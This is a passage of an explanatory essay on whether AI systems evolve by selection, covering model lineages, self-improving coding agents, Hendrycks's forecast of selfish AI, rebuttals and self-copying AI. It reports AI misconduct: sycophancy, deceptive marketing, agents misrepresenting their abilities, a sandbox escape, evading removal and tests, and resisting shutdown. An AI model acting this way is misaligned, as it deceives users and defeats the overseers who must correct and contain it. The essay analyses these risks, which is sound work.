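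The equation also describes change without identifying its cause. If the models with the most descendants happen to have long names, the first term will show selection for long names, even if nobody cares about them. The equation can still help check a forecast. Someone who predicts that competition will give AI systems a certain trait, such as selfishness, has to show either that the first term is large or that engineers would have a separate reason to put the trait in.

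### What family trees on Hugging Face show

Laufer and colleagues looked for inheritance in each model's metadata, the labels that record details such as its licence, languages and task. They treated these labels as a stand-in for DNA and measured how much different models' labels overlapped. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, and close relatives were generally more alike than distant ones.

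The exception was that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. If mutations were random and independent, siblings would resemble each other less, because each child would differ from its parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. For siblings to be more alike, they must have changed in the same direction. For example, a parent might support ten languages while both its children list only English.

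Individual traits showed the same tendency. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and tasks differed in 23%. Laufer and colleagues then looked for an order of licences in which most changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The best order fitted 84% of the changes, compared with about half if changes were random. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. For tasks, the best order fitted 95% of the changes. Models also came to support fewer languages and shifted strongly to English, and a child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's.

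In the Price equation, these shared shifts belong to the transmission term, where undirected changes would largely cancel out. Measuring the selection term would require testing whether models with a given trait leave more descendants, which the comparisons between parents and children don't measure.

The evidence is stronger for developers' habits than for models' abilities. A licence is a legal choice, and two models with identical labels could behave very differently. Software also fills in some of this information. About 30% of derived models have documentation containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", so siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same tools. Comparing the models' weights or behaviour could give a different result.

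Some family trees on the site are nearly 40 generations deep, so changes have had time to accumulate. Merges, which combine the weights of two or more parent models, resemble the offspring of sexual reproduction. Laufer and colleagues found them much rarer than other kinds of descent and left them out of the similarity analysis.

### Programs that breed coding agents

Some researchers have built populations with variation, inheritance and selection on purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They began with one coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 rounds then went as follows:

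1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code to make a child.
3. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive and faces 50 more tasks. The strongest agents face 200 in all.

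On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agents stayed the same, and only the code around it evolved. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a step that generates several solutions and chooses the best. These improvements also helped a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

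A version that kept no population of agents and always modified the latest working one did worse, because one bad change handicapped every agent after it. In the version with the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected them.

Besides choosing the benchmarks, the researchers set the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not edit those rules. Under natural selection, as in Lewontin's flask of bacteria, reproductive success compounds, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to lower an agent's chance of being selected as a parent as it accumulates children. It also never removes a working agent from the archive. This process is selective breeding, except that each agent suggests how its own offspring should differ.

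Later systems hand more of the process to the agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. The agents' accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71% on new papers. The first agent never gave answers in the required format, so part of this gain came from learning to do so. In a typical run without an archive, accuracy stayed at 0.

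*Hyperagents* kept the evaluation fixed and, in its main experiments, the rule for choosing parents too. It also reports early trials in which the system could change that rule. If agents controlled both the rule and the evaluation, the process would no longer count as breeding by people.

### AlphaEvolve and how far its relatives evolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs that solve a particular problem, not AI systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications that include data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for multiplying matrices. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026)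 applies the system to encryption on Google's AI chips, with a programmer supplying the instructions, the first program and the evaluator.

Choosing the evaluator can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Animal breeders face the same difficulty when they select for an easily measured trait and get something they didn't want.

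Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems, each with 100 rounds of changes. The best program was typically only four generations from the starting program in programming contests and six in mathematics. Most of the other changes led to dead ends. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common change was adjusting numbers in an existing method, although changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise its score.

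Some of the gains appeared only on the test used for selection. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had adapted to the visible test at the expense of the hidden one. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve system improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden test, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 on the same hidden test.

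AlphaEvolve was not one of the four, so its runs might differ. Still, these results suggest that a system can have every part of an evolutionary process yet do little of what makes natural selection powerful, which is building complex adaptations from many small improvements over a long line of descent.

### Which populations come closest

Tierra, where no person chooses among the programs, is the closest digital match to textbook evolution. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are the next closest in structure. Each has a real population and copies code faithfully, and the code's success depends largely on what it does. Unlike in textbook evolution, their variation is guided and people set the tests, so experience with breeding is a better guide to them than experience with wild animals.

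A commercial model series is much further from being an evolving population. It has few members, engineers redesign it extensively between releases, and it takes ideas from many sources. Knowing what the developers are trying to build and what their tests fail to catch is more useful for predicting the next model than knowing how natural selection works.

Open-weight models are the disputed case. Müller and colleagues argue that they look "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which variants spread. Boudry replies that people with different preferences are still breeders. The Hugging Face evidence fits Boudry's description better, since developers' preferences are the most likely explanation for much of the shared direction of change. His description would fit less well if software began selecting which models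 to copy and modify without human review. The traits that spread would then depend on the software's selections, and developers might not know what those traits were.

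## Judging whether selection would make AI systems selfish

Hendrycks expects competition to spread selfish AI even if most developers would prefer otherwise. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. For an AI, this information might be its weights, its code or a design that other developers imitate. Selfishness in this sense requires no intention. Male lions often kill their rivals' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner, and genes for doing so spread whether or not the lions understand why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines selfish traits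 more simply, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

This definition is broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that leaves someone jobless by automating a task is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. He also calls AIs selfish if they are altruistic towards one another but not towards people. His forecast could therefore come true through ordinary commercial success, even if no system resists being switched off. He notes that selfishness does not always mean self-preservation, since a worker bee that dies defending the hive helps copies of its own genes to survive. Evidence that AI is displacing workers would support the forecast in Hendrycks's sense, but would do little to show whether AI will fight for its own survival.

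### How competition could favour selfish agents

In Hendrycks's story, companies give AI agents more work as the agents become cheaper and more reliable. After months without having to correct the agents, managers stop checking their work to save money. They replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the agents access to bank accounts or control over other agents. Companies and countries that hold back fall behind their competitors.

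Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects not to be caught, so it will sometimes get better results. If customers see only the results, they will choose the second agent and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks adds that people are less likely to switch off an agent that has become part of their daily operations, so agents that make themselves hard to remove will last longer. A careful developer can't prevent this by building safe agents, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete them.

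The story holds only if misconduct is more profitable than honesty, even after penalties and lost customers. Hendrycks's historical evidence doesn't establish this. He describes how AI moved from programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could read, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. Developers accepted less transparency for better performance, but that doesn't mean they or their customers would accept agents that cheat them.

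Hendrycks also has to explain why AIs would not evolve to be kind to people, since natural selection has produced plenty of altruism. One source is kinship. According to a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

r × B > C

where C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so help that costs one offspring must bring the sibling more than two. People and AIs share no ancestry, which puts r at or near zero. Hendrycks concludes that kin selection would make AIs favour each other over us.

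Animals also help others who can return the favour, or when helping earns them a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks these incentives would protect people only while they have something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable than any human, they would gain as little from cooperating with us as we do from cooperating with ravens. Groups that cooperate can also outcompete groups that don't, but he expects groups of only AIs to do better than groups that mix AIs and humans.

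Hendrycks's case against reciprocity is about a future in which AIs no longer need people. For now, people supply the chips, the electricity and the customers, and they copy the AIs that are useful to them. An AI that lacks altruism also need not be hostile. Kinship and reciprocity explain why animals that compete for food and mates sometimes hold back. A system with no drive to compete doesn't need that restraint, so Hendrycks needs a reason to think that selection will give AIs such drives.

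### The reply that AI is bred

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks reaches his conclusion by changing what he means by natural selection. He shows that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets, but then predicts the traits that uncontrolled selection produces in the wild. Developers try to weed out AI systems that seem deceitful or power-hungry, much as dog breeders weeded out aggression. Selfishness should be a disadvantage as long as developers keep doing this.

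Hendrycks anticipated this objection in an appendix. He thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little when the breeders are competing with each other, because they have to choose whatever keeps them in business. A breeder who rejects a selfish agent may lose to one who accepts it. People may also notice a bad trait too late to remove it, as with the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

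Whether selection would make AI systems selfish depends on what the competition rewards. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that economic competition would erode its standards. These cases show that competition doesn't have to reward danger. But AI failures can be harder to notice than plane crashes, since a customer may never find out that an AI adviser gave bad advice. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is also harder to regulate than nuclear reactors, because it has many uses and engineers understand little of what happens inside it.

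### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known experiment on breeding for behaviour began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started with 130 silver foxes, mostly from a commercial fur farm. They tested how each pup reacted to a person who offered it food and tried to stroke it, and bred only the tamest, usually no more than about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They limited the foxes' contact with people so that the foxes couldn't become tame just by getting used to humans.

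Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the fox pups in the tenth generation belonged to an "elite" class that sought human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. By the twentieth generation, the share had risen to 35%. The researchers later bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes attacked people who approached their cages.

In 2019 Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged the usual account, in which the experiment turned wild animals into something like dogs. They traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Some foxes there were already friendly and had white patches, one of the physical changes that people had credited to selection for tameness. Trut and colleagues replied that the Siberian foxes differed considerably from the Canadian ones. The criticism mostly concerns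 how wild the founders were and whether tameness brings a set of physical changes with it. It casts much less doubt on the finding that tameness itself responded to selection.

The experiment therefore supports Boudry and Friederich on one important point, because it shows that breeders can change behaviour in a chosen direction within a few decades without understanding the biology behind it. But Belyaev and Trut selected for something they could see directly, and the foxes did not work out what the test was for. An AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

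Domestication doesn't make something safe either. Fighting dogs are domesticated, and AI systems that an army selected for their ability to kill would be fully domesticated too. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted, as with the new potato varieties Boudry and Friederich mention that turned out to be poisonous.

### The 2026 dispute over breeding

Müller and colleagues think Boudry makes breeding sound too reassuring, since tests of a system's behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes a million independent tests without a failure, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails fewer than three times in a million uses. At a billion uses a day, that still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

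Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, and the foxes show how far such breeding can go. But a breeder's mistake usually starts with one litter, which leaves time to notice it before it spreads, while a developer can release a flawed model to millions of people in a day.

A second objection is that platforms and criminals may select for traits other than the docility a developer wants. Boudry counts all of them as breeders and answers that, because they want different things, all AI is less likely to evolve towards one selfish type, just as dog breeds have diverged. If an AI is addictive, he says, the harm comes from people pursuing profit, as it does with cigarettes. This helps assign blame, but forecasting AI's effects requires predicting which traits will spread. Having many different selectors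 offers little protection if most of them reward the same harmful trait.

Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding AI differs from breeding animals in what it selects for. A diagram in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts the two. Farmers have selected for traits that don't help animals escape human control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in, but an AI that is better at finding software flaws may be harder to confine.

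Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. After decades of improvement, they play far better than any human but are no harder to control. He concludes that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance, which has to be programmed or evolve over thousands of generations of blind selection. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is weak evidence about systems that write code and use the internet. One of Boudry's readers raised the case of an agent running on OpenAI models that broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An agent could do this to complete an assigned task, without any desire to dominate. Instrumental convergence is a separate reason to expect such behaviour, though Boudry considers that argument weak.

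The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive, whatever the cause, and that this could give them leverage over people. Boudry, like Drexler, thinks such behaviour is mostly imitation of human writing. In biology, he argues, a deceiver's genes spread because the deception works, but "nothing about its future propagation depends on" how well a deployed language model deceives anyone. He adds that developers retrain models when they find such behaviour, so deception should make a model less likely to propagate. With Friederich, he also argued that a model that hides its selfish aims in order to survive selection must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish.

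That last argument is sound, but it doesn't rule out deceptive behaviour spreading without a hidden plan. Developers use ratings from users and testers to decide what to train and release, so deceptive behaviour can spread simply because it improves those ratings. Boudry is reassured that newer models score better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they act as people intend. But we would expect better scores whether models were becoming safer or selection was favouring models that are good at passing the tests.

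Müller and colleagues want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, because the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, as when opposition to genetically modified rice left children without a source of vitamin A. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides still disagree, largely about how well people can judge the AI they are breeding.

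### Users who reward flattery

Wright doubts that ordinary users will select for honesty. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *The God Test*, he argues that companies competing for users train their AIs to have the traits users prefer, which often do not include honesty. He expects AIs to take on the roles of friends, therapists and lawyers, who are sometimes supposed to shade the truth. Hendrycks makes a related argument that when people reward an AI for being right, they are really rewarding it for saying what they believe is right, which encourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

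OpenAI ran into this problem on 25 April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead.

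The episode supports Wright, because user approval helped produce the flattery and then helped it pass the final checks. It also supports Boudry, because people noticed the problem and the company removed it within days. But this flattery was blatant, and a model that agreed with its users only slightly too often might have passed the same checks and stayed in service.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Now that OpenAI was measuring sycophancy, it could select against it. But when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, many users protested, including some who had become emotionally attached to the older model. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, until February 2026. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that people would resist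 the removal of AIs they had grown fond of.

Later experiments suggest the preference for flattery is widespread. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Wright fears this pattern, although people saying they would use a model again is weaker evidence than people choosing it over a rival.

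In another 2025 study, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Misleading claims increased even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

### A market that selected for wrong answers

These studies train models on people's approval, or on simulated approval. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, applied selection to a model's prompts instead of training the model. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different prompts. In each of 25 rounds, they answered a question that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The program replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a new one,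 which used a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least four times in five to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market charged agents one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote and did not penalise mistakes. Their output fell from 309 tokens per question to 160, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator". Agents make more mistakes when they do less working, so selection for short output also selected for wrong answers.

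No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none could have planned this. In a third group, where the program replaced agents at random, accuracy tended to rise, so the rewording alone can't explain the fall. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

This is good evidence that competition can spread a trait nobody asked for. The useless but cheap agents are also selfish in Hendrycks's sense, since they spread at their customers' expense. But they showed no sign of wanting power or protecting themselves. The experiment shows how harm could arise without selfishness in the everyday sense, which fits the title of a 2026 paper by the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

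Real customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this, but note that in some fields people can't check the answers or don't bother. They also describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents competing for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

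### A model of selection and removal

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, and can set terms that reward an AI for good work, as employers do with staff.

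A simple model can include both. Suppose a population contains honest AI systems and self-serving ones, and each system's descendants are of the same type. For every copy an honest system leaves, a self-serving one leaves 1 + s, where s is its advantage. In each generation, developers find and remove a share d of the self-serving systems before they are copied. The odds, meaning the number of self-serving systems for each honest one, then change as follows:

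new odds = old odds × (1 + s) × (1 − d)

Suppose self-serving systems start at 1% of the population, or odds of 1 to 99, and have a 5% advantage. If nobody removes any, the odds grow by a factor of 1.05 each generation. They reach 1 to 1, or half the population, after *t* generations, where 1.05^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94.

The self-serving type declines if (1 + s)(1 − d) is less than 1, where s is its advantage and d is the fraction of self-serving systems that developers remove in each generation. If the advantage is 5%, developers have to remove more than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of these systems in each generation to make the type decline.

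| Advantage of self-serving systems | Share of them removed each generation | Result, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | Half the population after about 94 generations |
| 5% | 3% | Half the population after about 251 generations |
| 5% | 10% | Down to 0.1% after about 41 generations |
| 50% | 10% | Half the population after about 15 generations |

Whether s is positive depends on Cowen's point about pleasing people. If users dislike self-serving systems and can recognise them, s is negative and the type declines even if nobody removes it. If self-serving systems please users more, as flattering ones seem to, s is positive. Cowen's contracts would reduce s by making misconduct less profitable, if the buyer can detect it. The 5% figure is an illustration, because nobody has measured this advantage in real AI products.

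The length of a generation matters too. If each product release is a generation and releases come a year apart, 94 generations take almost a century, which gives people plenty of time to notice what is happening. If software copies and rewrites agents every day, 94 generations take about three months.

Training may also keep producing new self-serving systems by accident. Suppose developers remove 10% of them per generation, but one in every thousand descendants of honest systems turns out self-serving. Self-serving systems then settle at about 1.8% of the population instead of dying out. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage each one can do.

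The outcome depends most heavily on how well tests distinguish self-serving systems from honest ones. A test that removes 10% of each doesn't change the ratio between them. The 4.8% threshold also assumes that every self-serving system is equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that one in a hundred of them has a heritable trait that lets it pass the test, while the test removes all the others at once. Developers would eliminate 99% of the self-serving systems in the first generation and seem to have solved the problem. But the hidden ones, at first only one in 10,000 of the whole population, would keep their 5% advantage and make up half the population after about 189 generations. The test would only have doubled the time self-serving systems took to reach that share. A different kind of test that caught just 5% of the hidden systems in each generation would make them decline, though very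 slowly.

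## Judging the case of AI systems that copy themselves without human control

In breeding, a person chooses what gets copied. If AI systems copied themselves without anyone choosing among them, the ones best at copying themselves would spread, whether or not they were useful. In the 2026 dispute, Boudry and Friederich reject most of Hendrycks's argument, but they agree with him that AIs reproducing without supervision could gravely threaten human societies.

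Such systems would not have to be clever. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects despite being far simpler than they are. It adds that AI and people share resources, so an efficient self-copying system would "sooner or later" divert some of what people need to live. That assumes nothing stops its growth first, such as the owners of the computers it runs on.

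### Why removal can breed resistance

An antibiotic kills the bacteria that are vulnerable to it. Any that carry a protective mutation survive, take over the space and food the others leave behind, and pass the mutation on. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to contain evolving AI to have the same effect. In a passage Boudry quotes with approval, they write that any control that is less than 100% effective "will select for the capability to circumvent the control". Boudry notes that people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

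Doctors can slow resistance by attacking in several ways at once. Brian Hie, who researches phages (viruses that kill bacteria), hopes to combine several genetically distinct phages because bacteria would struggle to resist them all (Stanford University, 2026). The arithmetic would be similar for software. Suppose one self-copying program in a million can evade a given removal tool, and one in a million can evade a second tool that works differently. Among 100 million programs, about 100 would survive either tool alone. If the two kinds of evasion are independent, the chance that even one program survives both is about 1 in 10,000. Using the tools one after the other would lose much of this advantage, because survivors of the first could multiply before the second was used.

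The comparison with antibiotics holds only if the programs vary. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a tool that catches one of a billion identical copies will catch them all. Resistance can evolve only if something changes the copies and later copies inherit the changes. An AI that rewrites its own code could make such changes.

### Evolution inside closed simulations

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray reported in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* what happened when he let programs copy themselves without setting them a goal. His system, Tierra, was a virtual computer running inside a real one. Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns on the processor, and when the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting them, starting mostly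 with the oldest and most error-prone. It also flipped bits at random, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents.

In Tierra, a change to a single bit started parasitism. It made a program miscalculate its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions, leaving out the part that does the copying. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, so the short program used its neighbours' copying instructions. Programs that resisted these parasites appeared, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance. Other programs evolved to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Their descendants came to rely on one another to reproduce, and programs only 27 instructions long then exploited them.

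Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions the system carried out. With about 375 programs in memory, each needing some 800 instructions to copy itself, that is roughly ten generations. The whole arms race took only a billion instructions, or a few thousand generations.

Tierra was an easier environment for self-copying programs than the internet is. Its programs all ran on the same kind of processor, could read and run each other's code, and were given processor time. Self-copying software on the internet faces passwords, bills and incompatible machines, and a large AI model also needs expensive chips. Ray had also designed Tierra's instructions to tolerate random changes. He called ordinary machine code "brittle" because almost any random change breaks it, and he doubted that computer viruses would ever evolve. Brittleness is less of an obstacle now that a language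 model can deliberately rewrite a program and leave it working, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Avida is a later system of the same kind and, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, the most widely used. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used it to study hosts and parasites in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Hosts earned resources by performing logical operations. A parasite could infect any host that shared one of its operations, and then took 80% of the host's processor time. The hardest of the nine operations evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without, although it earned no extra reward. Many parasites could still infect older types of host, so hosts escaped by evolving operations that few parasites could perform, which were usually harder. If the same holds outside Avida,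 a long campaign against self-copying software could make the software more complex.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that resembles such a campaign more closely. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever an organism mutated, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test area and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The test area always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to "play dead" by not copying when they met those inputs. Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. Some organisms responded by doing the tasks that sped up their copying at some times and not others, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded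 by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

These organisms could not plan, so evasion does not require intelligence. But Ofria overcame their evasion because he owned the machine and could see every organism and its ancestry, and nobody can see everything running on the internet in that way.

Lehman and colleagues picked 32 stories from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection shows what can happen but not how often. Most of the stories are about programs that people were breeding for a purpose. Digital evolution also tends to stall. When Ray measured how far his programs could shrink, different runs got stuck at 22, 27 or 30 instructions. Stepney (*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, 2025) finds that no virtual system has yet met all her requirements for life, which include adapting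 to new circumstances without limit. The simulations are good evidence that parasitism and evasion arise easily, but they don't show that self-copying programs would become ever more capable.

### How close the danger is

Müller and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems are increasingly able to copy themselves. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They decline to give a date, because AI companies disclose little and progress in AI speeds up further progress.

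In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild hosts for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. In his later essay, Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which escaped AIs would cause trouble. That weakens the comparison, but it would also make those AIs harder to guard against.

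The two sides are closer on timing than their tone suggests. Boudry finds it plausible that self-copying AI is "bound to" get loose at some point, by accident or on purpose. He thinks the danger would develop slowly because such systems would start out domesticated. One of his readers similarly notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them.

How slowly selection would produce a drive for dominance depends on the number of generations needed. Boudry says thousands of generations of blind selection in one essay and millions in the other. A program that copied itself once an hour would reach a thousand generations in six weeks, but a million would take 114 years. Tierra's arms race took thousands of generations, among programs far simpler than any AI agent. Nobody knows how many generations it would take to undo an AI model's training, or whether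 a large model could copy itself nearly as often as once an hour.

### Whether an outbreak would end in stalemate

If AI did escape human control, Boudry expects a lasting arms race that neither side wins. He calls computer viruses the closest analogue. Some alter their own code to avoid detection, but for decades defenders have caught up with every virus before it infected all computers.

This record shows that defenders can keep up with human attackers, but it is little evidence that they could keep up with software that evolves, because most computer viruses change only when a programmer changes them. A stalemate can also be harmful. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. Bacteria and antibiotics are also in a stalemate, and Scientific American reports that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States.

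Boudry next argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In Tierra, most parasites died off when hosts became scarce because they could find no copying code to use, and the hosts then recovered. The same limit would apply to AI as long as it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But self-copying software directly exploits computers, and it could do people great harm while the computers kept running.

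Boudry adds that viruses often become less lethal. The myxoma virus did after Australia released it in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed over 99% of infected rabbits at first, and milder strains soon became common, but those strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

Invasive species are a harder case for him. The brown tree snake arrived on Guam in the 1940s and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. As birds became rare, it survived by eating lizards. In 2023 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions. The worst invasions usually happen when the invader and the native species have not evolved together, and self-copying AI would not have evolved with people.

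Most invasions fail, though. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, took parasites from earlier stages of Avida communities and released them into later stages of the same communities. Only 3.1% of the invaders established themselves for the long term. In 1.1% of cases the diversity of hosts changed substantially, with losses of up to 32% and gains of up to 12%, and these cases were very hard to predict. These invaders and hosts had common ancestors, so unrelated invaders might do more damage. Similarly, even if many AI systems escaped without causing harm, the next escape could still be harmful.

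People are the other exception. Boudry concedes that our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction, but attributes this to a clever species facing "large and dumb" ones, whereas escaped AIs would face obedient AIs working for us. The defenders can share a discovery worldwide within hours and have lawful access to far more computers. But this defence works only if the obedient AIs are at least roughly as capable as the escaped ones and remain obedient. Boudry thinks only a "fast takeoff", in which an escaped AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond, could threaten human survival. However, the snake on Guam needed only a lasting advantage and something else to eat to cause extinctions, and it never improved itself.

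### What precaution would cost

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that when society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

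Boudry gives other examples of harm from precaution besides genetically modified rice. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel pollution. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. But he also cites Cass Sunstein, a longstanding critic of the precautionary principle, who makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

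How strong Boudry's objection is depends on the measure. Banning the release of self-replicating agents, which he supports, would do little harm, because few useful products need to spread without permission. In its summary, HUN-REN also calls for centralised human control over the reproduction of AI that is "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would stop people from freely copying and modifying open-weight models, as developers on Hugging Face do every day. Boudry's examples are a reasonable argument against a rule that broad.

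### When a deployment becomes a lineage

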